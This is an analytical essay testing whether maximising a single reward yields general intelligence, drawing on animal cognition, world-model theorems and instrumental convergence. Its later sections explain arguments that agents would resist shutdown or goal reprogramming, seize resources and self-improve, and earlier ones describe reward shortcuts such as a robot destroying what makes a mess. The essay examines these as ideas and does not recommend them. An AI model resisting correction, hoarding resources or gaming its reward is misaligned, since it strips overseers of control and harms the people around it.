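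One of their examples is similar to the squirrel. Selection may give a species an excellent memory for where it stored its food without making it any cleverer in other ways. Another example shows that skilled behaviour can look more thoughtful than it is. A digging wasp measures a hole before putting a larva and some prey in it, but if something interrupts the wasp at any point, it has to start the whole sequence again.

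Burkart and colleagues contrast this with evidence for general intelligence, most of which comes from correlations between test scores. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that a 1993 analysis by John Carroll found across more than 460 data sets. A statistical technique called factor analysis can summarise this pattern as a single factor, g, which typically explains about 40% of the variation in scores. It is also closely related to working memory, with an average correlation of 0.72, and predicts school achievement and job performance better than specific abilities on their own.

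Researchers have looked for the same pattern in other animals by giving individuals a range of tasks and checking whether those that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Burkart and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. But the pattern might have other causes, so they propose further tests of whether it reflects reasoning and flexibility. Results from rodents increasingly pass these tests, but researchers have hardly tried them on primates or birds.

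Some critics reject the inference from the correlations. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction from which we can learn nothing about how a mind works or how it evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a similar objection in the title of their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

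The correlations could mislead because a general factor describes how individuals differ from each other, while the richness premise is about how much each of them can do. If mice had only separate specialised mechanisms in their brains, but some were healthier or calmer than others, those mice would probably do better on every task, and a general factor would appear. In a species of equally brilliant generalists, scores wouldn't vary, so there would be no factor to find.

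The case for flexibility in animals doesn't rest only on I.Q.-style correlations, which the critics rightly say are poor evidence of mechanism on their own. Silver and colleagues give a reason to expect flexibility that doesn't depend on test scores. An early human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and so have to cope with polar bears or lions and build with ice or mud. The same person might later go blind, meet locusts or fight a war. A brain has no room for the knowledge needed for every possible life, so it has to learn what its own life requires.

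This argument fits well with the case for specialised mechanisms, because stable problems favour dedicated solutions while unpredictable ones favour learning. Burkart and colleagues describe the minds of people and other vertebrates as a mixture of skills that develop automatically and skills that take effort to learn but become automatic with practice, as reading does. They also stress how much young animals gain from others while acquiring skills.

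A long list of subgoals therefore isn't enough for the richness premise. An environment might require a hundred abilities and still favour a hundred separate tricks, if the problems stayed the same from one generation to the next. The agent would then satisfy the premise as stated but have little of the flexibility that Silver and colleagues want from it.

### What our own existence can tell us

Natural selection produced people, who are generally intelligent. Shulman and Bostrom explain why this is much weaker evidence than it seems that selection for survival and reproduction tends to produce general intelligence.

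They compare two possibilities. In the first, a smooth series of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level intelligence, which evolves on most planets with life. In the second, workable designs are so rare that it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. In both cases, everyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so we cannot tell from our own existence which possibility is true. Similarly, interviewing only lottery winners would not reveal the odds of winning.

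How much we can still learn depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. According to the self-indication assumption, one's existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. This strongly favours the first possibility, on which the universe is full of observers, almost regardless of what happened on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people find this objectionable. They find that, under common alternatives to the assumption, the evolutionary record is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, although it rules out many specific versions of that idea.

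Other clever animals, such as octopuses, are better evidence because they didn't have to evolve for us to be having this discussion, as some intelligent species did. In slides published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Shulman argues that the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants was relatively easy to evolve from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. The step from their level to ours may still have been extremely unlikely. The common ancestor may also have had an unusually promising nervous system, without which we wouldn't be here.

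Even if intelligence evolves easily, this only weakly supports the richness premise. It would show that selection often produces intelligence somewhere on a planet, while the premise says that success requires it. Bacteria still survive without intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that better information processing can do an organism more harm than good, because it uses energy and delays maturity. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from what it learns.

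### Evolution and learning within a lifetime

So far, "reward" has meant both a signal that an animal's brain receives and the animal's reproductive success. Silver and colleagues also group the two together when they give "hunger or reproduction" as examples of an animal's overall reward. A squirrel's brain receives hunger signals throughout the day, and they can change what the squirrel does next. It receives no running measure of reproductive success, which shapes brains over generations. Squirrels whose genes happen to build better foragers leave more offspring, so later squirrels are born with better brains.

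Silver and colleagues acknowledge the difference. They suggest that selection for reproductive success may explain the brain a baby is born with, and that learning from an internal reward may explain how it becomes an adult brain. But if natural selection built the squirrel's memory for places, hunger only drives the squirrel to learn where the nuts are. In that case, the squirrel doesn't show that an agent could develop such a memory from scratch just by trying to avoid hunger.

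*Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) bears on how many animals learn from reward in this way. It starts from Daniel Dennett's distinction between Darwinian creatures, which adapt only over generations through natural selection, and Skinnerian creatures, which also learn by trial and error during their lives. Godfrey-Smith adds another kind, which learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. This kind of learning doesn't require an animal to discover which of its actions are rewarded.

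Drawing on a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates, he finds that learning to predict is extremely common, even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Trial-and-error learning is much patchier. Researchers have reported it in bees, crabs and crickets, but not in spiders, wasps or any kind of worm. These gaps are hard to interpret, because experimenters may have used the wrong test or not published a negative result. The two kinds of learning are also difficult to tell apart. For example, *C. elegans* avoids food that has made it sick, which could count as either.

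The patchy distribution of trial-and-error learning among animals suggests that it evolved several times, so it must be worth having in a fair number of environments. But the patchiness also suggests that many successful animals do without such learning, and those animals can't be examples of what learning from reward produces.

Evolution also had resources that no single learner has. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in all living animals at around 10^25. They estimate that a computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second to simulate this many neurons over a billion years of evolution in one year. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed about 10^16. A more efficient search could reduce the required speed by many orders of magnitude, but they can't say whether by 5, 10 or 25.

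Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a close copy of nature is the best environment for evolving intelligence. A designer could probably evolve it more efficiently in an artificial environment that selects for abstract reasoning and general problem-solving, since much of the selection in nature is for other traits. This is close to the opposite of the proposal by Silver and colleagues, who hope that a rich environment will make the choice of reward unimportant. If Shulman and Bostrom are right, a designer who wants intelligence should select for it fairly directly.

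### Tasks with a low ceiling

An agent may also need few abilities because it soon reaches the maximum reward. Noughts and crosses is a simple example. Each of the nine squares is empty or contains a nought or a cross, so there are at most 3^9 = 19,683 boards, and an agent can store a good move for every one that comes up. Two players who make no mistakes always draw, so once an agent plays perfectly against such an opponent, being able to plan a holiday or recognise a face won't increase its reward.

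The ability needed to reach the maximum reward matters, but the size of that reward does not. Chess and noughts and crosses can both give at most +1 for a win, but beating a good chess player takes far more skill than playing noughts and crosses perfectly. Against a weak opponent, such as a child, even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can gain by learning which traps that opponent falls into, which takes a little social intelligence.

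The best level of an ability can be low in complicated environments too, because abilities use resources. In the jellyfish model, each improvement to the sensor prevents fewer errors than the last but uses the same amount of resources. Past some point, a better sensor makes the jellyfish worse off. Maximising therefore produces a jellyfish with a mediocre sensor, however complicated the sea is. Sensing can use a lot of energy in real animals too, and a blowfly's retina alone uses 8% of the fly's energy.

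Competition is the usual reason to think that ceilings won't stay low. If the jays learn where squirrels hide nuts, the squirrels have to find better hiding places, and then the jays have to look harder. But an arms race doesn't have to favour intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom mention the long contest between parasites and immune systems, which has absorbed much natural selection without making either side better at planning.

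### Shortcuts

If a robot's reward is battery life, an obvious way to earn it is to stay on the charger. This takes hardly any ability, and it works as long as the charger has power.

How much the power cut matters depends on how far ahead the robot plans. If its discount makes it plan about 20 days ahead, a power cut that comes once in ten years is barely worth preparing for, and sitting still may be very close to optimal. A robot that plans a century ahead has reason to get a generator, learn to repair it and perhaps build good relations with the electricity company. The two robots have the same world and goal, but the second needs far more abilities because its return includes later rewards that the first almost ignores.

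The robot on the charger needs fewer abilities than its designer intended. Glukhov's kitchen robot destroys everything that makes a mess. It mostly needs different abilities, because the family will resist and call the police. A robot that locks the kitchen door and keeps the key would fall between these two cases.

A shortcut therefore counts against the richness premise only if it is easy and well rewarded. To find out whether a reward requires many abilities, we have to look for the least capable policy that earns a high return. This is difficult in practice because designers tend to think of the solution they want.

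Designers can close a shortcut once they have noticed it. If they penalise the robot for breaking plates or harming people, it has to clean around people and their belongings, which probably takes many abilities. Glukhov argues that this work never ends, because designers must recheck all the old constraints, and perhaps add new ones, whenever a household gains a toddler or a parakeet. He also thinks a more capable robot needs more constraints. If so, a rich world with a simple reward may not require many abilities until designers add the constraints.

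Some shortcuts also make the environment simpler. Once Glukhov's robot has emptied the house, it has only dust to deal with. It now needs very few of the abilities it used to empty the house, and if it keeps adapting to its surroundings, it may lose the rest, much as animals that moved into dark caves lost their sight.

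## Does an agent built for one reward become able to pursue others?

Suppose designers have removed the shortcuts and an agent must do many things to earn its reward. According to the transfer premise, such an agent can also achieve many other goals. An invented example helps show when this premise holds.

### Food in a building of twenty rooms

Imagine a building of 20 rooms, each with four doors to other rooms. An agent lives there, and its only reward is food. (This is an illustration, not an experiment that anyone has run.)

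At first the food is always in room 7. The best policy has to get the agent there from any room, and a signpost in each of the other 19 rooms, pointing to the right door, would be enough. An agent that followed these signposts would earn as much reward as any agent could, but it would still go to room 7 if we wanted it in room 12.

Now suppose that the food can appear in any of five rooms, and that a different musical note plays depending on which room it is in. The agent has to learn to reach each of the five on cue, so it can reach a quarter of the building's 20 rooms. It can achieve a much smaller share of more complicated goals. There are 20 × 19 = 380 ways to visit one room and then another. Even if the agent can chain its trips, it can manage only 5 × 4 = 20 of these, or about 5%. With three different stops, it can manage 60 trips out of 6,840, which is less than 1%.

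If the food can appear in any of the 20 rooms, the same reward for food trains the agent to reach every room, because reaching each one becomes a subgoal. One reward can therefore produce competence at many goals if those goals were already among its subgoals. The example gives no reason to expect competence at anything else, such as carrying a chair or closing a door, which the agent may never have done.

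The agent also responds to the food signal, not to instructions, so telling it to go to room 12 has no effect. Somebody who controls the notes can send it there by playing the note for room 12, but if there is no food there and the agent is still learning, it will presumably come to ignore that note. It is a very limited goal-conditioned agent, since it accepts only places as goals, and only while it can find food there.

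### What a model for one reward can leave out

The transfer premise would be much easier to defend if the agent learned a map of the building while looking for food. A map is a simple world model, an approximation of how the environment changes in response to actions. An agent with a map can plan a route to a room it has never had a reason to visit.

But an agent can maximise one reward with a model that is badly wrong, as Grimm, Barreto and colleagues showed in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). (Two of them, Singh and Silver, were also among the authors of "Reward is enough".) They argue that we should judge a model only by the calculations for which the agent will use it. The main calculation updates the value of a state, which is the expected return from that state onwards:

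T_π[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

Here v is the current estimate of every state's value, A is the action that the policy π picks in state s, r(s, A) is the expected reward for that action, S′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. If an agent repeats this update, its estimates converge on the true values for its policy. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same update for every combination of the two.

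An error in an agent's model that does no harm under one reward can be serious under another. Suppose a faulty lift goes to room 4 half the time and to room 9 the other half. Room 4 is worth 10 units of future food and room 9 is worth nothing. The agent's model has the lift always going to room 15, which is worth 5. The model is wrong about every trip, but the average is 5 either way, so the agent's plans for finding food don't suffer. Then the reward changes from food to water. Rooms 4 and 9 are dry, and room 15 is worth 8. The lift is now worth nothing, but the agent keeps taking it because it is worth 8 according to the model.

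Each additional value function the model must get right rules out more wrong models. Grimm and colleagues show that, for an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, the space of acceptable models has at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) dimensions, where m is the number of policies and k the number of value functions, if the policies and value functions are suitably independent of one another. Each dimension is an independent way the model can be wrong.

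A complete description of our building takes (20 − 1) × 20 × 4 = 1,520 numbers, if each door might lead to any room with some probability. Suppose the agent's policies together try all four doors in every room, and its model has to be right about five value functions, one for each food room. The bound on the number of ways the model could still be wrong is then 20 × (80 − 20) = 1,200. With 20 independent value functions, one for each room, the bound drops to zero and only the true model is left.

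These figures describe what the agent needs, but a real learner may learn more. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that classical methods train a model without regard to its eventual use, so the model may include irrelevant aspects of the environment. Modelling those aspects is wasted effort for an agent with one reward, but the transfer premise requires it.

### When many goals force a full model

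An older result seems to imply that every successful agent has a model. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 blog post, John Wentworth writes that the paper may have the most misleading title and summary of any maths paper he has seen.

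Conant and Ashby prove a much weaker claim. Richens, Abel and colleagues explain in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the theorem shows, under strong assumptions, that an agent which makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, and that the theorem counts this policy as the model. A policy that takes the same action in every state, such as always going through the left-hand door, would therefore count as a model of the environment.

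*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a more careful version, in which an agent succeeds in regulating its environment exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about that environment and updating them. This result doesn't support the transfer premise either, because an observer can interpret the signpost follower this way even though it can't find room 12.

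According to *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the original theorem and its simpler variants reveal nothing about an agent's internal structure. Wentworth's result, known as the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, gives a condition under which a regulator must build a model. It relies on an information bottleneck, in which the regulator observes the system, has to compress what it has seen into a small memory, and only afterwards learns which task it faces. If the possible tasks are so varied that any difference in what it ought to believe could matter for at least one of them, it must preserve all those differences. An optimal regulator that uses as little memory as possible then has to store a full model.

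A rough count for the building shows how this works. A signpost picks one of four doors, which takes 2 bits, so the 19 signposts for one destination take 38 bits. A map has to record where each of 80 doors leads. Picking one of 20 rooms takes about 4.3 bits, so the map takes about 346 bits. (This ignores the effort of planning a route from the map, and any regularities that would make the map shorter.)

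| Possible destinations | Signposts only | Map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 bits | 346 bits |
| 5 | 190 bits | 346 bits |
| 10 | 380 bits | 346 bits |
| 20 | 760 bits | 346 bits |

An agent with 350 bits of memory can store signposts for up to nine destinations, but it needs something like a map to reach all 20. With only five food rooms, the memory limit favours signposts instead. The theorem also applies only to an optimal regulator that stores no more than it must. An agent with plenty of spare memory could learn all 380 signposts without ever forming a map.

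### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that an agent must have a world model if it is competent at a wide enough range of goals with several steps. For such agents, the proof contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses.

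The environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules. The agent can see which state it is in and can reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "go to room 3, open the north door, then come back to room 3", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent is goal-conditioned and has a maximum failure rate δ, meaning that for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least 40% of the time.

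Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another particular state. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent is optimal (δ = 0) and at most 0.10 if δ = 0.5. Greater depth can offset frequent failure. An agent with δ = 0.9 might succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, but if this holds for goals of depth 1,001, the bound is again 0.07. The bound is less informative for rare events. If a door opens once in a thousand attempts, the bound for an optimal agent at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about that door.

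The proof works by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose a sticky door in room 3 opens 70% of the time, and we want to find this out by watching the agent. We give it the goal of either pressing a red button and then having the door open at most k times in 50 attempts, or pressing a green button and then having it open more than k times. Between attempts, the agent has to find its way back to room 3. If k is 0, the red option will almost certainly fail, so a competent agent presses green. If k is 50, the red option can't fail. As we raise k, an optimal agent switches from green to red when k reaches the median number of openings, which is 35. We then estimate the door's chance of opening as (35 − 0.5)/50 = 0.69.

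Fifty attempts correspond to a depth of 101, because each attempt involves two subgoals and the button adds one more. The bound includes the failure rate because an imperfect agent may choose the worse option when the two are nearly equal, and so switch a little early or late.

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the next step, its choices put no limits on the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal for every immediate goal. Suppose such an agent wants to be in room 4 on the next step. It has to know which door is most likely to lead there, but it makes the same choice whether the two best doors have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 or of 0.2 and 0.1. Their proof uses an extreme case in which every action has the same effect, so every choice is optimal.

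They also tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals built from up to 50 subgoals, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked well on average. However, these agents planned with an explicit model they had learned, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model, but not that agents without an explicit model acquire one.

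### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that an agent is competent at many goals and concludes that it has a world model. For the transfer premise, we would need to start with an agent that has learned from one reward and show that it is competent at many goals. The signpost follower in our building can't take a goal as an input, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The theorem could still support the premise indirectly. The proof requires the agent to be competent at only n composite goals for each transition, and Richens and colleagues suggest that some sets of simple tasks, once learned, give an agent enough knowledge in principle to generalise to any task. If the subgoals of one reward happened to include such a set, the agent's policy would contain the information it needs for every other goal in that environment, even if the subgoals didn't include all the goals we care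 about.

But the goals in the proof are peculiar because each covers every possible sequence of outcomes from 50 attempts, about a million billion (2^50) in all. A squirrel may never face a choice like this. The paper says other sets of tasks should also work, and its simplified method uses easier ones, but it doesn't show that foraging would work.

An agent may also have the information without being able to use it. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, and they note that the agent may not plan with it. An observer might work out a route to a new place by questioning the agent for days, but the agent may not be able to work out the route itself.

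A further limit is that general intelligence, by definition, includes coping with "different circumstances". Richens and Everitt (2024) had already shown that an agent needs a causal model to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that such adaptation requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment. Suppose a lamp always lights at the moment a door unlocks. An agent can get around the building as it is without knowing whether the lamp controls the lock or the lock controls the lamp. If somebody removes the bulb, the agent needs to know which controls the other to predict whether the door will still unlock.

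Richens and colleagues suggest that the risk of death could explain why animals have world models. An animal that may not get a second try has to succeed the first time at a range of tasks, which is the competence the theorem assumes. The suggestion may be right, but the theorem doesn't establish it, because the theorem also requires that every state be reachable from every other, and a dead animal can't return to any earlier state. The proof depends on this condition because it uses repeated attempts, and an animal that dies on its third attempt at the door can't make the other 47. A sprained paw that heals or berries that grow back would satisfy the condition, but a plate that stays broken would not.

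### Random, short-sighted and uneven agents

Two papers from 2026 relax some of the other assumptions. One of them, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully see. Both changes make the theorem more relevant to animals. A squirrel, for example, never sees the whole forest.

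For random agents, the failure rate has to be below one half. The button example shows why. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between red and green and then does its best succeeds half the time, because exactly one of the two outcomes must occur. It therefore does at least half as well as the best agent while revealing nothing about the door. Randomness also makes the estimate less precise. For P = 0.5, a depth of 101 and no failures, Cifuentes's bound is about 0.11, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

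Cifuentes also assumes less about how general the agent has to be. He replaces the goals of depth n, whose number grows doubly exponentially with n, with a simpler family that grows only exponentially. For example, when n = 5, 2^n is 32, while 2^(2^n) is about 4.3 billion. This makes it more plausible that an ordinary set of subgoals would be enough. But the agent still has to be competent at many goals, and every state still has to be reachable.

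Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether agents like those in the original theorem exist. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and its actions depend only on the current state and the goal, no bound below 1 on its failure rate can hold for goals of every depth. Small errors compound over long sequences. An agent that does 99% as well as the best agent on each leg of a journey does 37% as well over 100 legs and less than 1% as well over 500. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which needs competence only up to some fixed depth, but that assumption becomes more demanding as the depth grows.

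Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time. If an agent is competent at goals that test a particular door, they can bound the error in what its choices reveal about that door, however badly it does elsewhere. For P = 0.5 and n = 100, the bound is about 0.005 with no failures and 0.037 with a failure rate of 0.1. (One awkward feature is that their certification procedure takes the true probability as an input, so somebody already has to know it.)

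An agent built for one reward seems better described as having this patchy knowledge. The agent in our building with five food rooms would know the doors on its usual routes and could be quite wrong about the rest. How many other goals it could achieve would depend on how many can be reached through the same doors.

### When the reward changes

Even if an agent can't pursue a new goal immediately, it might adapt quickly once its reward changes. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Peter Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with one reward can generalise to new states of the world, but they see a problem with new tasks. Because the agent has only ever observed its current reward, they argue, "it has no basis for adapting its behaviour" when that reward changes significantly.

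They prefer an agent that receives several rewards separately and learns about all of them, including those that don't matter much at the moment. Suppose that room 7 provides 6 units of food and room 12 provides 5 units of water. An agent that receives only the total goes to room 7, since 6 is more than 5. If a drought doubles the importance of water, room 12 becomes worth 10. An agent that kept separate records can work this out at once, but one that recorded only the totals can't, because its records don't show how much of each total came from water.

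The objection holds for an agent that remembers only how much reward each action brought. But an agent rewarded for food can also see the water in room 12 and may remember it. If it also has an accurate map, it can plan a route there as soon as water starts to matter. Richens and colleagues make the general point that an accurate world model can be used to find a good policy for any well-defined objective, without further experience of the environment.

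Skills can carry over too. An agent that has learned to open doors for food doesn't have to relearn this when the reward is water. The map also speeds up learning. If the reward moves to room 12 without warning, an agent with a map has to find it only once and can then return to it from anywhere. The signpost follower has to correct its signposts one at a time, and it starts with a strong tendency to go to room 7.

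So "no basis" is too strong, but the reply works only if the agent learned more than its old reward required. A value-equivalent model may have left out the water, since water made no difference to finding food. The objection by Vamplew and colleagues is therefore strongest against agents that learn little beyond what their one reward requires.

The agent also has to discover what the new reward is, which a map doesn't show. If the reward is now for stacking chairs, the agent might wander for months before it stacks two by accident. The agent with separate rewards for food and water has the same difficulty. It is ready for a new balance between food and water, but it has no advantage over other agents in discovering a reward for stacking chairs.

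An agent with one external reward might also develop internal ones. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of taste receptors, which reward an animal immediately for eating nutrients whose benefits come later. An animal with separate appetites for salt and sugar is better prepared for a shortage of either than one with only a general appetite for food. They accept that an artificial agent could in theory develop such signals, but it would have to modify its own internal structure to use them. They therefore think it more practical for designers to build in several rewards from the start.

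### The cost of generality

An agent with a single reward gains nothing from knowledge it will never use to earn that reward, and acquiring and storing that knowledge takes time and memory. If the agent's capacity is limited, useless knowledge can also crowd out what it needs. For example, an agent that fills a small memory with details about the wallpaper may have no room for the route to the kitchen. Grimm and colleagues prove that fitting a limited model to predict everything as well as possible can produce a model that is wrong for the task, even when another model of the same kind would be exactly right.

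This puts the transfer premise in tension with the richness premise, which relies on a complex world. As the world becomes more complex, an agent can model a smaller part of it, and its reward does more to determine which part. Richens and colleagues similarly conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Where such a model cannot be learned, there is no guarantee that an agent will generalise to long tasks.

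Uncertainty about the future, however, can give an agent reason to learn more than it currently needs. If food sometimes turns up in a room where it has never been before, an agent that has explored the whole building will do better than one that knows only its usual routes. Exploring then increases the expected return, even though the agent will never use much of what it learns. Some subgoals may also be useful for almost any goal, so that an agent trained on one reward has already learned most of what it would need for another. How general a reward-maximiser becomes therefore depends on how unpredictable its own future subgoals are, and not on the variety of goals that somebody else might later give it, unless those goals affect its reward.

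Engineers who want a generalist usually build variety directly into the objective. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the aim as a policy that takes a task as input and earns a high average reward over many tasks and environments, with a different reward function for each task. Under this objective, learning about the whole building is no longer wasted effort, and transfer is mostly a question about tasks outside the training set.

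### Skill and the speed of learning

So far we have mostly asked what an agent can do after training. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that this is the wrong thing to measure. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. A system can become skilled at a task because its designers built in the right knowledge or because it practised an enormous amount, and in either case we can infer little about its intelligence from the skill.

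Two agents that can both reach all 20 rooms have the same skill. If one needed 200 trips to learn the building and the other needed a million, Chollet would call the first more intelligent, assuming they started with similar knowledge. The difference shows when we move them to a new building, where the slow learner's million trips may help it very little.

By this definition, the transfer premise must mean that learning to maximise one reward makes an agent faster at learning to maximise others. The 20 rooms don't support this if the building never changes, because a policy that has found all the food gains nothing more from learning quickly. If the agent instead wakes up in a different building every morning, it must learn each new layout quickly or go hungry, so the same reward favours fast learning. This is the best case for the view of Silver and colleagues, who give the example of an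 early human who might be born in the Arctic or in Africa.

Even this agent is fast only at learning where food is. It has never had to work out what earns a reward, because it has always been rewarded for finding food in a room. It would become good at working this out only if the environment kept changing what it had to do to get food. It might be fed for opening doors one day, stacking chairs the next, and doing what a visitor asks the day after. Understanding requests would then be a subgoal, and the agent would follow instructions as long as doing so led to food.

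An agent in such a world still receives only one number, and if it does well, it can achieve a wide variety of goals. People who work for money are similar, because other people will pay for a huge range of things. That variety comes from the employers, so in effect the environment sets the agent one task after another, much as the Legg and Hutter measure does with its many environments. It is much less clear whether survival in the natural world does the same for an animal, which has no employer.

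## Do different final goals call for the same subgoals?

An agent trained on one reward would be much better prepared for other rewards if they all required similar abilities. According to the robustness premise, almost all of them do. Silver and colleagues offer little support for this beyond their examples, but AI safety researchers have long studied a related idea called instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to share certain subgoals, such as staying alive and acquiring resources.

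### Long rows and full columns

Silver and colleagues claim that an agent needs many subgoals to achieve a single goal. Instrumental convergence is the separate claim that many different goals require the same few subgoals. In this made-up table, a tick means that an agent with the goal on the left needs the subgoal at the top.

| Final goal | Stay in working order | Get money | Know the tides | Know chess openings | Recognise birdsong |
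|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect pebbles | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Win chess tournaments | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Photograph rare birds | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |

Silver and colleagues' claim is about how many subgoals a single goal requires, while instrumental convergence is about subgoals that every goal requires. Either can be true without the other. For example, each goal might need a hundred subgoals that no other goal needs, or every goal might need only money and a working body.

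The robustness premise requires that each goal need many abilities and that different goals need mostly the same ones. Suppose each goal needs 100 abilities. An agent that has mastered one goal has only ten abilities to learn for the next if the two goals share 90, but 95 if they share five. Even the 90 shared abilities may achieve nothing without the other ten. For example, an agent that can travel to a chess tournament and pay the entry fee will still lose every game if it can't play chess.

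Some shared subgoals can make up for missing skills, though. A pebble collector that has learned to earn money, find things out and win people's cooperation could hire a birdwatcher or take chess lessons, as people often do. If pursuing one reward makes an agent good at gaining resources, information and cooperation, the transfer premise becomes more plausible, because the agent has already practised what almost any other goal would need.

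Animals that share a subgoal may need different abilities to achieve it. Squirrels and trout both have to stay alive, but one climbs and the other swims. This matters less for the robustness premise, which compares different rewards for the same body in the same world. A squirrel rewarded for pebbles instead of nuts would face the same hawks and winters, and would still have to eat. This seems to me the best reason to believe the premise.

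### The usual list of shared subgoals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals, acquire resources and improve themselves. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless somebody specifically counteracts them. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar list that also included developing better technology. He argued that achieving these subgoals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

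The argument for self-preservation is that an agent that no longer exists can't collect pebbles, win at chess or fetch the coffee. Exceptions, such as an agent whose only goal is to switch itself off, look rare.

The argument for goal preservation is similar. If somebody reprograms the pebble collector to care only about birds, it will collect fewer pebbles. That is a bad outcome by its present goal, so it has a reason to resist. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) object in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has the old one. This is true after the change, but the collector decides whether to allow the reprogramming while it still wants pebbles, and at that moment refusing is a means to getting more of them.

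Resources such as energy, materials and money are useful because an agent can turn them into many other things. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built a formal model of this in 2015. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes the model as a universe divided into regions, with an agent that moves resources between them to maximise its total utility. The agent is willing to strip a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to do so if the resources will achieve more elsewhere. A pebble collector that cares only about beaches would treat a forest this way.

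Self-improvement is the subgoal most directly relevant to general intelligence, because it means improving one's abilities. An agent that plans and predicts better will usually get more of whatever it wants. But it may improve only in ways that help it achieve its own goal. A pebble collector has much more reason to get better at predicting tides than at predicting elections.

### Useful to have, worth pursuing

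Bostrom moves from the claim that something would be useful to the claim that agents will pursue it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow rejects this step. He says that being a billionaire would help him achieve many goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. He also imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery shop as soon as possible. Stopping to enhance its own intelligence would delay the delivery.

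The robustness premise depends on the stronger claim, that the shared subgoals are worth pursuing. An agent develops an ability through practice only if the practice is worthwhile, which depends on the agent's goal. Learning economics is hardly ever worthwhile for an agent rewarded for a single delivery of milk, but it might be for one rewarded for every pint delivered over the next fifty years.

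### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalise instrumental convergence mathematically. (Alexander Turner is an AI researcher, not the Turner of the jellyfish model.) A simple case illustrates the main idea.

An agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single end state, where the agent stays for ever. The right door leads to a hall with three more doors, each with its own end state, and the agent can pick any of them. The agent is so patient that only the reward in its end state matters.

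Suppose we know nothing about the reward, so we draw a reward for each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each end state is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four are behind the right door, so an optimal agent goes right with probability 3/4. With 99 end states behind the right door and one behind the left, it would go right 99% of the time.

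The theorem doesn't require the rewards to be drawn independently. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest reward behind the right door. Turner and colleagues call each reassignment a permutation. They prove that if the end states available after one action include a copy of those available after a second, then at least as many permutations favour the first action as favour the second. This is what they mean by "most" reward functions.

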